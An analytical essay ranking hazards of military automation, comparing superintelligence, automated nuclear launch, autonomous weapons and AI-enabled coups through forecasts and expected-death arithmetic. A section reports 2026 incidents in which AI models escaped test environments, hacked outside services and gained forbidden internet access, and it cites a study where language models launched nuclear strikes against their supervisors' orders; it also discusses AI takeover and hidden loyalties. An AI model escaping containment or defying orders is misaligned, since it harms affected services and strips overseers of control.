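In the right-hand column, AI experts gave the AI figures and 13 nuclear experts gave the nuclear ones, whereas the same group of superforecasters answered about both hazards. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. The experts' extinction figures have nearly the same ratio, although both are much higher than the superforecasters'.

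The order changes because the forecasters expected some people to survive a nuclear war. Based on the superforecasters' median forecasts, only about 2% of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with 18% of AI catastrophes. Many participants doubted the predictions of a severe nuclear winter, or pointed out that people in the Arctic and on remote Pacific islands were unlikely targets.

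If future generations count heavily, then, both groups' figures put AI above nuclear weapons. If only living people count, the result is close. Suppose that every catastrophe short of extinction kills 800 million people, the minimum under the definition. The superforecasters' medians then give

AI: 0.38% × 8 billion + 1.72% × 800 million ≈ 44 million expected deaths

nuclear: 0.074% × 8 billion + 3.926% × 800 million ≈ 37 million expected deaths

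If a typical nuclear catastrophe killed 5 billion people instead, the nuclear total would rise to about 202 million and easily exceed the AI total.

These totals cover the risk from all nuclear weapons, not just the risk that automation adds. Even with the higher total, automation would have to account for more than about 22% of the nuclear risk for nuclear autonomy to do more expected harm than AI. With the experts' figures and the same assumptions about deaths, the threshold is about 75%. The AI estimates are also too broad, since they include disasters that don't require a superintelligence, such as a terrorist using AI to make a pathogen. The comparison is therefore some evidence for ranking superintelligence higher, but it isn't conclusive.

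There are good reasons to distrust the individual numbers. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* point out that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out. In a parallel survey, members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. The effect on experts might be much smaller, but nobody had tested it.

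Some people see a much wider gap between the two hazards. The philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk over the 100 years from 2021 at 10% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

Since 2022, AI has progressed faster than both superforecasters and domain experts predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared their predictions with results up to 2025. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and domain experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level that month. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions that had resolved, and accuracy on those questions had almost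 no correlation with views about long-term risk, so the results don't show which group is right about extinction.

### Newer estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert sees a 2% chance that it kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The estimate rises to 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030.

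With rapid progress, the median estimate for a catastrophe from any cause was 15%. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total from each person's answers, and the median share was about two-thirds with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

The survey has no separate figure for nuclear weapons. With rapid AI progress, all causes other than AI, including nuclear war and pandemics, would have to share the remaining third. This suggests these experts would rank advanced AI well above a nuclear war in which AI played no part. But some respondents may have counted a nuclear war started by an automated system as an AI catastrophe, so the survey doesn't show whether superintelligence or nuclear autonomy ranks higher.

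In a 2024 survey, the median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045, and the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance. These estimates can't be compared directly with those from the AI survey because the death toll in the AI question was about 100 times higher.

### A hazard that doesn't exist yet

A known danger deserves some priority over one that might never arise, so an obvious objection to ranking superintelligence first is that nuclear arsenals exist and superintelligence doesn't. Simmons-Edler and colleagues make a similar point about conventional autonomous weapons, which are already replacing soldiers in some roles and can make wars more frequent without superhuman ability.

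The objection works better for nuclear weapons in general than for automated launch, which no country is publicly known to have built either. So both hazards at the top of the ranking are hypothetical. However, a nuclear-armed state already has the missiles and sensors and could automate a launch whenever its leaders chose to, while developers of a superintelligence would need further advances that might take years or never come. Some people expect these advances soon, including Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. According to Common Dreams, he warned in November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving" and that people could lose control of it.

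Other critics accept rapid progress but doubt that it would lead to a takeover. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but expect the speed of social change to depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on AI's abilities. They reject the view that a superintelligence would remove every such bottleneck. They consider making AI share human goals only one of many layers of defense needed against AI risks, and they especially want more resilience. An earlier essay by two of them, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet and objects to treating it as something like a separate species.

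Their case fits well with RAND's list of requirements. An AI may need only seconds to work out how to make a dangerous gas, but someone has to build, supply and operate the plant, and inspectors or neighbors might notice. Such bottlenecks would make a takeover less likely and give people time to respond. They offer much less protection against automated launch, because the missiles are already built and in their silos.

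These bottlenecks consist largely of people, and people may choose to remove them, so slow adoption protects society only while it lasts. A company that gives AI control of its factories to cut costs, or a military that does the same with its supply lines, would remove some of the obstacles that a hostile system would otherwise have to overcome.

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a more basic objection in a letter quoted in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, by Alexander, a widely read blogger on AI. Pinker argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit. He says that any intelligent system solves some problems better than others and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that if the trend continues, some later model will be more intelligent than people.

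That answers the doubt about whether AI can surpass humans, but not the point about experiments. A superintelligence designing a new pathogen might still need laboratory tests, which take time however clever the designer is. Pinker's argument therefore gives more reason to expect a slower, more visible danger than to expect no danger.

### The containment failures of 2026

Nobody can test a superintelligence, but developers can check whether they can contain and correct their current models. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. In response, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

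The models had found a software flaw that gave them access to the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains that they were running without their usual safety restrictions because OpenAI had expected them to stay inside the test environment. The breach was therefore partly a failure of ordinary computer security and is poor evidence of how the models would have behaved with the restrictions on.

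In the same month, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described problems with a model built to work on tasks for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to it and used the failures to design better tests.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reduced its models' connections to the internet but kept a few for purposes such as logging. This didn't prevent another escape. In September, an AI agent in training that should have had no internet access got online and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models on September 20. When it had its own AI agents look for weaknesses in the remaining connections, they found ways to get some internet access through almost all of them. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet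 access for frontier model training* reports that training restarted on October 1 without internet access.

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI writes that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm," meaning that it can't fully count on its models to behave as intended. During training it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring instead. It also has its strongest models repeatedly try to break out so that engineers can find weaknesses.

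These events make one part of the case against superintelligence more credible. If models that are not superintelligent can get past security their developers considered adequate, a far more capable system would probably find weaknesses that neither people nor weaker models had noticed. Each time, OpenAI also discovered a type of failure only after it had happened, which is tolerable when the result is a hacked website but not when the system could prevent its own correction.

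The incidents are much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would try to harm people. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the models were trying to take power or kill anyone, and reaching a chatbot is far short of running a chemical plant. People could also still intervene, since OpenAI halted its training for 11 days and no model prevented it. A superintelligence might be able to resist such a halt, but success or failure in halting today's models can't establish that.

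## Could anything else rank above nuclear autonomy?

A contagious biological weapon could kill as many people as a nuclear war, and a permanent world dictatorship might be worse. Neither clearly disproves the claim that only a superintelligence would be a riskier form of military automation than nuclear autonomy. Using an autonomous drone to deliver a contagious disease adds little to the danger, because the disease spreads by itself, and a permanent world dictatorship may be impossible without a superintelligence. AI that commands whole armies is another candidate, but it could probably kill on a nuclear scale only by starting a nuclear war.

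### Biological and chemical weapons

Kallenborn's Brookings essay puts autonomous chemical and biological weapons in the same top tier as nuclear ones, although the three differ greatly in how many people they could kill. A chemical weapon harms only the people it reaches, so its toll depends on how much an attacker can deliver. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Poison gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, when several industrial powers used it for years. The smallest nuclear war in the scenarios discussed earlier would directly kill 27 million.

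A contagious disease spreads far beyond its first victims. The 1918 flu killed 50 million to 100 million people, according to Grey and Segerie, when the world's population was about 1.8 billion. The same share of today's population would be roughly 220 million to 440 million, a range that includes the 360 million killed directly by the largest nuclear war in those scenarios. Modern medicine would save many flu patients, but an engineered pathogen could be deadlier than flu.

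In *Drones of Mass Destruction*, published in War on the Rocks, Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek, a nonproliferation scholar, considered what drone swarms would add to each kind of weapon. They expect little change in the harm from nuclear weapons, which already do so much damage that better delivery hardly matters. They expect a bigger effect on chemical and biological weapons, which militaries have mostly abandoned, partly because they are unreliable and kill indiscriminately. In 1968, nerve agent drifted from a US Army test site in Utah onto a farm and killed thousands of sheep. The public outcry helped bring about the review that ended the American biological weapons program. If drones made chemical and biological weapons more reliable and precise, governments might find them easier to justify. Kallenborn and Bleek add that treaties, public opinion and political leaders could still hold governments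 back.

Their argument is stronger for chemical weapons than for contagious diseases. Even if a drone delivers a contagious disease precisely, the disease can then spread to people who weren't targeted, without any further use of drones. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which a robotics company at war with governments releases drones carrying pathogens and uses its private vaccine as a bargaining chip. The bargaining fails and most of humanity dies within months, with the drones playing only a minor part.

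AI could increase the biological danger much more by giving advice than by steering drones. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that the skill to cause a plague and the desire to kill at random seldom occur in the same person. An AI that could guide an untrained person through the work would remove this protection. Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 suggested that AI might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. Amodei concedes that many potential attackers may lack the patience or fear infecting themselves, but he still sees a serious risk of an attack that kills millions. However, a chatbot that helps a terrorist is neither an autonomous weapon nor a form of military automation.

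The comparison should therefore count only the risk that autonomous delivery adds. In the earlier example, automated launch caused 180,000 expected deaths a year. If a deliberate pandemic would kill 200 million people, autonomous delivery would have to raise its annual probability by 0.09 percentage points to cause as many expected deaths. If the probability was 0.1% without drones, this increase would nearly double it. Kallenborn and Bleek give no reason to expect such a large effect for a contagious agent.

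Governments also have a strong reason not to start an epidemic, because it could reach their own people. Amodei is generally skeptical of international cooperation on AI but thinks biological weapons may be an exception, since even dictatorships don't want massive bioterrorist attacks. If a disease did escape, it would be difficult to defend against because it would keep spreading while governments organized testing, vaccines and treatment.

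### War at machine speed

Militaries already use AI to speed up commanders' work. CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’* reports that a US Army corps used AI to process intelligence with 20 people instead of 2,000. Under automated command, AI systems would go further by choosing targets, moving forces and responding to enemy attacks across a whole front, while people set general goals without approving each action. This would require capable AI, but not superintelligence.

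In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, Scharre explained why a military might accept this. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, had asked how the United States should respond if its rivals' machines made faster but worse decisions. If slower forces lose battles, each side has to automate to keep up, even if neither wants to. Some Chinese scholars call the point at which combat becomes too fast for people a "battlefield singularity." Scharre thinks this might be several decades away, and notes that senior American officers strongly prefer to keep people in control.

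Two automated forces could provoke each other, much like the advisory programs in Johnson's fictional Taiwan crisis, but with no leader approving each step. Even if every system followed its instructions, the two countries could be at war before their leaders understood why. Scharre calls this a "flash war" and warned in 2018 that it would be disastrous (CNAS, 2018).

The name refers to the stock-market "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. An investment company's automated program started selling $4.1 billion of stock futures at a rate based on trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This increased trading volume, so the first program sold even faster. US shares lost almost $1 trillion within minutes, then regained most of it in less than half an hour. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), such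 loops are hard to stop because competition forces traders to use programs much faster than the people supervising them.

Markets have protections that wars lack. In 2010, a Chicago exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after it resumed. Exchanges later canceled thousands of the day's most extreme trades, and regulators introduced similar "circuit breakers" for individual stocks. Nobody can pause a war for both sides at once or cancel the deaths it has caused, so in these respects a flash war would be worse than a flash crash.

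Distance makes a flash war, the military equivalent of a stock market flash crash, less likely. A sell order takes effect almost instantly, whereas ships and aircraft need fuel, ammunition and time to travel. If software chose 10,000 targets in a second but the bombers needed six hours to reach them, leaders would have that time to call each other. Machine speed matters most when weapons are already close to their targets or the attack is digital. Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, summarizes his view that cyberwar already moves at machine speed while logistics slow physical war. Most weapons also still need a person's permission to fire, whereas trading programs have standing permission to trade.

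A flash war with conventional weapons would probably kill fewer people than a nuclear war. The Second World War killed about 70 million people, but over six years. In its opening hours, a flash war would be fought only with the weapons already in place, and a war that lasted years would give people many chances to regain control.

Critch and Tsimerman describe a conventional flash war that kills almost everyone. Countries guard their borders with fleets of tens of millions of drones. Leaders who want to look tough write "red lines" into the software that trigger an immediate attack when crossed. Each counterattack crosses another red line, leaders who try to stop look weak, and the machines keep fighting as people die. But if there were 50 million drones, each would have to kill 100 people to bring the toll to 5 billion, so the scenario depends on automated mines and factories that could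 keep supplying the fleets while society collapsed.

Escalation to nuclear war requires fewer assumptions. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that an American program to connect sensors and commanders across the armed forces also covers nuclear command. They cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, who put 12 language models in simulated crises and found that some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders. Better reasoning didn't prevent this, though the models are now old and the crises were fictional. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, warns that people could become mere observers of wars fought at "algorithmic speed," but still considers AI in nuclear command the gravest risk.

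Like decision support, automated command could rival automated launch in expected harm because more governments are likely to adopt it. If a nuclear war would directly kill 360 million people, automated command would need to raise the annual chance of one by only 0.05 percentage points to match the earlier figure of 180,000 expected deaths a year, but nobody knows whether its effect is that large.

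The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests copying the stock market's circuit breakers. A country that paused its forces would be vulnerable if its enemy kept attacking, so both sides would need to agree on the rules in advance. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous weapons, modeled on a Cold War one that helped American and Soviet ships avoid dangerous encounters. Such an agreement could help even without inspections, since both countries would want to avoid an accidental war.

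Stricter limits would be hard to verify. During the Cold War, inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable test for what an AI system will do. Political support is also weak. In February 2026, the United States, China, Russia and Israel declined to sign a joint declaration at an international summit on military AI, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

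### An army that needs no soldiers

People who seize power by force usually need soldiers to obey them, and an army of obedient machines would remove that need. In Moscow in August 1991, a coup collapsed after three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses a different coup as a precedent for a sudden takeover by AI: the Chilean armed forces' overthrow of President Salvador Allende in 1973, which began 17 years of dictatorship. That coup is a closer match for a takeover by people.

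Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button," so that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this danger more fully in a 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups. They write that a head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone at an AI company could also give AI systems secret loyalties that buyers fail to detect, or a small group could keep the most powerful AI to itself and use it to plan a coup.

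An automated army could also be stolen through a cyberattack, a vulnerability that human armies don't have. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that such an attack would be especially attractive because the attacker would gain control of the weapons instead of just disabling them.

The issue became public in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that constitutional protections depend on soldiers who would disobey illegal orders, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to end the company's contracts or compel it to cooperate, according to Salon's *Hegseth threatens Anthropic over killer AI limits* (2026). The Pentagon denied that it wanted AI for either purpose, according to *US Accused of Using AI For Spying, Killer Robots* (Borzou, 2026). By September,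 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). This suggests that a company's refusal is a weak safeguard when the government can buy from someone else, though it is not evidence that anyone was planning a coup.

The Decoder reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses Anthropic of exaggerating risks to win regulations that would hurt its competitors, and that David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, made a similar accusation. A commercial motive would be a reason to examine Amodei's argument carefully, but it wouldn't make the argument wrong, and researchers outside the company share his concern.

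### Could a dictatorship become permanent?

A seizure of power would need to last a very long time to rank above nuclear war. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not by itself show that a catastrophe or a permanent loss of control would follow. Anyone who predicts either outcome has to explain how the power would become harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it would fail.

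Dictatorships have ended through mutinies, mass protests, strikes, foreign pressure and the deaths of rulers. Automated forces wouldn't mutiny for the reasons people do. AI surveillance could identify opponents before they organized, and strikes would have little effect if machines did most of the work. Surveillance doesn't require very advanced technology. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems under different kinds of government and found that the features that enable repression, such as merged databases and weak oversight, don't depend on highly accurate AI.

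Succession and foreign pressure would be harder to eliminate. When the ruler died, rivals might fight over whom the machines should obey, unless the ruler had already programmed them to obey a successor. Other countries, some of them nuclear-armed, could support the opposition or threaten war. Amodei worries that a very powerful AI might find nuclear submarines or disable warning satellites, which would weaken the threat of retaliation. He also describes a world divided among several dictatorships, none able to defeat the others but each able to control its own people. Such a division could last longer than a dictatorship in one country, but the rival governments would still have reasons to undermine one another.

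A death toll misses most of the harm in such a future. The coup in Chile led to thousands of deaths, but it also took away the political freedom of a whole country. One rough way to compare a dictatorship with a war is to count years of life. If each person killed loses 40 years, a nuclear war that directly killed 360 million people would cost 14.4 billion years of life. Suppose that living under a dictatorship makes each year worth 10% less. A world dictatorship over 8 billion people would then do harm equivalent to losing 800 million years of life every year:

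years needed to match the war = 14.4 billion ÷ 800 million = 18

| Dictatorship | Years to match a war that kills 360 million | Years to match a war that kills 5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One country of 100 million people | 1,440 | 20,000 |
| Whole world | 18 | 250 |

The 10% is arbitrary, and some people would refuse to weigh freedom against life at all. Using 1% instead would make every number in the table ten times as large. But with either figure, a dictatorship in one medium-sized country would have to last for more than a thousand years to do as much harm as a large nuclear war, while a permanent world dictatorship would eventually do more harm than any finite number of deaths. The case for ranking an automated army above nuclear autonomy therefore depends on whether its rulers could control most of the world and stay in power for centuries.

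Whether superintelligence is the only exception may also depend on how capable an AI this would require. A government might keep control of one country with drones and surveillance software not much better than today's, but conquering the other nuclear powers would probably take something close to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Amodei imagines. An AI with those abilities might count as a superintelligence. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, an online post about the paper by Davidson and colleagues, adds that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it and would have few others to help keep it under control. If the AI had goals of its own, it could take power from them.

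## Can these hazards be ranked separately?

Analysts can rank these hazards by what each could do on its own, but not by how much danger each adds overall, because one hazard can cause another. Drones that hunt submarines could make nuclear war more likely, and so could a race to build a superintelligence. A superintelligence that turned on people might kill them with nuclear missiles.

### From conventional weapons to nuclear war

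In the Rethink Priorities study of how AI might raise the risk of nuclear war, Oliver Guest made rough estimates for four pathways. Guest guessed that together they make nuclear war over the next 30 years about 30% more likely, assuming that nobody builds AI powerful enough to transform society. The increase is relative, so a 10% chance would become 13%. The table shows how Guest divided the increase among the pathways.

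| Pathway | Share of the added risk | Added to a 10% chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Countries become less able to retaliate | 45% | 1.35 points |
| Leaders delegate launch authority to AI | 30% | 0.9 points |
| Leaders get worse information | 20% | 0.6 points |
| Conventional autonomous weapons cause an incident or shift the balance of power | 5% | 0.15 points |

Guest calls these numbers subjective and didn't use a formal model. They also date from 2022 and 2023, before Ukraine was buying drones by the million.

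The largest pathway starts with submarines and with missiles on trucks or trains, which survive an enemy's first strike by hiding. Drones could gather far more sensor data than militaries have now, and software could search it for the hidden weapons. A country that expected to lose its missiles might then fire them first in a crisis. Its leaders might do this even if they were wrong to believe the enemy could find the missiles.

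Guest also gives reasons for doubt. Missiles in underground silos don't depend on hiding, although relying on them would push a country toward launching on a warning that might be false. An attacker who found every submarine would still have to destroy them all at nearly the same moment. The United States could supposedly track Soviet submarines for much of the Cold War by following them from their bases, yet it never launched a nuclear strike.

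The 5% in the last row probably understates how much conventional autonomous weapons contribute, because some of them belong in the first row too. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the BlueWhale, an uncrewed Israeli submarine designed to hunt other submarines, which can operate for two to four weeks and has taken part in NATO exercises. If such weapons accounted for more than about 56% of the first row, they would add more nuclear risk than delegated launch authority, even on Guest's figures. That seems high, since the first row also includes cyberattacks. But if they accounted for a quarter of it, their share of the nuclear risk would still more than triple.

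Drones have already attacked nuclear forces. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine launched more than 100 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases and damaged bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukrainian operators guided the drones remotely, and Russia didn't respond with nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that autonomous weapons could attack command centers too, and very quickly. They also expect drones could cause havoc without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, until the victim threatened force to stop them.

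A threat to submarines would also strengthen the case for automated launch, because submarines are the main reason the United States doesn't need a dead hand.

The pathway in the last row of the table covers more direct routes to nuclear war. A malfunctioning weapon might kill so many civilians that their government retaliates with nuclear weapons, or a country that is losing to an army of drones might use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. Guest doubts that machines would escalate a clash to nuclear war within moments, because poor battlefield communications would often delay any signal to nuclear forces. Fighting between nuclear powers also often ends without nuclear use. India and Pakistan attacked each other with drones and missiles for four days in May 2025 and then agreed to a ceasefire.

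### Cheaper wars

Simmons-Edler and colleagues are more concerned with autonomous weapons that work than with malfunctions. They assume, for the sake of argument, that these weapons will comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. Even then, a government that sends machines loses fewer of its own people, so it faces less opposition at home and can go to war more easily.

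They expect the effect to depend on the opponent. Two equally strong countries might fight more small conflicts, each of which could grow into a larger war. A strong country might invade weak ones more often. The weaker side would have no invading soldiers to kill as a deterrent, so it might turn to terrorism or assassination.

On this argument, more capable weapons make the problem worse. More accurate target recognition would lower a weapon's rank on Kallenborn's criteria, but total deaths would rise if it halved the deaths in an average war and the number of wars more than doubled.

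The argument is plausible but unproven. Simmons-Edler and colleagues judged in 2024 that autonomous weapons still had relatively little military significance, so there was no record to show whether they make wars more frequent. Cheap drones can also help a defender, as they have in Ukraine, and a government that expects an invasion to fail has less reason to start one.

### Could a race for superintelligence cause a war?

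Countries could fight a nuclear war over superintelligence before anyone had built one. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that no great power would stand by while a rival built a superintelligence alone, because the rival could either use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and put everyone in danger.

They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which a nuclear attack by either side would have destroyed both. Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain sole control of a superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They could begin with espionage and covert interference with AI training, then move on to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centers, and finally to a wider war.

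In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) suggest that states should threaten sabotage when a rival lets AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. They write that most forecasts put superintelligence months or years after that point, which would leave rivals time to act. They argue that the threat is realistic because AI data centers are huge and give off too much heat to hide easily underground.

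In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible. He thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Each would also have to guess how far the other had progressed, with no obvious point at which to attack. The result could be what he and two colleagues called "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror." In his view, nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on a readiness to strike first.

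Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single advance would give one country complete control. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States spread out and protect its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends making AI infrastructure more resilient instead of trying to restrict progress.

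Hendrycks and Khoja had already replied to similar criticism from Mazarr's colleagues. They argue that the race itself creates the danger of escalation, and that states would be tempted to attack with or without MAIM. In their view, agreed warnings and inspections would at least make states' behavior more predictable. They concede that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

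Both sides of this debate therefore accept that a race could lead to an attack, but they disagree about whether threats of sabotage would make one less likely. Estimates of the danger also differ greatly, as *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think either country might risk nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban Missile Crisis. The temptation would be strongest if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes it easier to imagine how such a conflict could start, since it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause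 of war.

Leaders might also misjudge the threat they were trying to prevent. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. Nobody could rehearse a strike that had to destroy an enemy's whole arsenal at once, and an enemy could respond to perfect missile defenses by smuggling bombs into cities. If Fearon is right, a rival's lead in AI is a poor reason for war. Karl Mueller replies in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so fear of a disarming strike could lead them to attack even if such a strike were impossible.

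Such a war is hard to place in the ranking. The deaths would result from the pursuit of superintelligence, even though no superintelligence would have harmed anyone and no machine would have decided to launch. The same race could also lead to automated launch. Rendall and colleagues expect it to leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and think automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind.

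### One death toll under two headings

A superintelligence would need some means of killing people. If it took over a country's launch computers and fired the nuclear missiles, one analyst could attribute the deaths to superintelligence and another to nuclear autonomy. A ranking that included both figures would count the same deaths twice.

For example, suppose there is a 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe this century and a 3% chance of a catastrophe caused by an uncontrolled superintelligence. If one percentage point of each is the chance that a superintelligence starts a nuclear war, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

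5% + 3% − 1% = 7%

and not 8%. Biological weapons create the same problem, since a plague designed by a superintelligence could appear under either heading.

Counting the overlap under only one heading fixes the total but not the ranking, because some disasters might need both hazards. Fearon considers the possibility that a very capable AI could hack into a nuclear command system. A country could respond by cutting the system off from all outside networks, and the AI would then have to trick or blackmail the people inside. Automated launch would remove some of those people, so each hazard would make the other more dangerous.

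Hazards can also become less likely together, or one can become more likely as another becomes less likely. The earlier estimate of a nearly 10% chance of disaster from five AI risks treated them as independent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that some may instead move in opposite directions. If an AI were unlikely to seize power for itself, people might have a better chance of using it to dominate others. The total might barely change, but research that made AI more obedient would reduce one of these risks while increasing the other.

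### Comparing the world with and without each kind of automation

The remedy is to ask how much the total risk changes when one kind of automation is added or removed:

added risk = total risk with it − total risk without it

Guest's 30% is an estimate of this type, because it compares the expected future with one in which AI has no effect through the four pathways. Such estimates are difficult because they require imagining the world without the automation. A country that gave up a launch computer might instead authorize more officers to launch, in which case giving up the computer would reduce risk less than it seemed to. President Eisenhower reportedly gave commanders overseas this authority because poor communications meant they might not be able to reach him.

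An example with invented numbers shows how much the links between hazards can matter. Two nuclear-armed rivals have a 5% chance of a limited clash each year, and each clash has a 1% chance of becoming a nuclear war that directly kills 360 million people. There is a 5% chance that one of them has automated its launches, which would add one percentage point to the annual chance of such a war. Autonomous drones kill 2,000 people a year. An analyst who ranks each hazard alone would put automated launch, with 180,000 expected deaths a year, far above the drones.

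Now suppose the drones make war cheaper, which doubles the chance of a clash to 10%. They also threaten submarines, which doubles both the chance that a clash becomes nuclear, to 2%, and the chance of automated launch, to 10%.

| World | Annual chance of nuclear war | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Neither drones nor automated launch | 0.05% | 180,000 |
| Possible automated launch, no drones | 0.10% | 360,000 |
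| Drones, no automated launch | 0.20% | 722,000 |
| Both | 0.30% | 1,082,000 |

Compared with a world that has neither, the possibility of automated launch adds 180,000 expected deaths a year and the drones add 542,000. The drones kill only 2,000 people directly and rank lowest when assessed alone, but they contribute three times as much as automated launch once the analyst counts their links to other hazards.

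In the world with both hazards, removing the drones would prevent 722,000 expected deaths a year, and removing automated launch would prevent 360,000. Removing both would prevent 902,000, which is 180,000 less than the sum. The overlap comes from the extra chance of automated launch that the drones create, which removing either hazard would eliminate. The method shows the effect of each change, but it can't divide the total risk into separate shares.

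The ranking depends on how strong the links are. If the drones raised the chances of a clash and of escalation by a tenth each, instead of doubling them, they would add about 40,000 expected deaths a year to a world without automated launch. They would then rank below automated launch again, although 95% of the harm they added would still come from nuclear war.

The same comparison applies to a policy that reduces one hazard and increases another, as MAIM might. Suppose that threats of sabotage lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point but raised the chance of nuclear war by two. Counting only people alive today, the lower chance of extinction would save 80 million expected lives. If a nuclear war killed 360 million people, the higher chance of war would cause 7.2 million expected deaths, and the policy would save far more lives than it lost. If the war killed 5 billion, the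 expected deaths would rise to 100 million and the policy would do more harm than good. The case for threatening a rival's data centers could therefore depend partly on how high soot from burning cities would rise, because that affects the death toll.

### How the order changes with the criterion

The next table ranks four hazards on four criteria but leaves out the links between the hazards. A 1 means the most harm, the most likely adoption or the best evidence, and an equals sign marks a tie.

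| Hazard | Harm to date | Worst case | Likelihood of adoption | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional autonomous weapons | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Nuclear decision support | 2= | 2= | 2 | 2 |
| Automated launch | 2= | 2= | 4 | 3 |
| Superintelligence | 2= | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Only conventional autonomous weapons have a known death toll. In the worst-case column, decision support and automated launch tie because either could start the same nuclear war. If the table included links between hazards, conventional autonomous weapons would tie with the other two, since they could also start that war.

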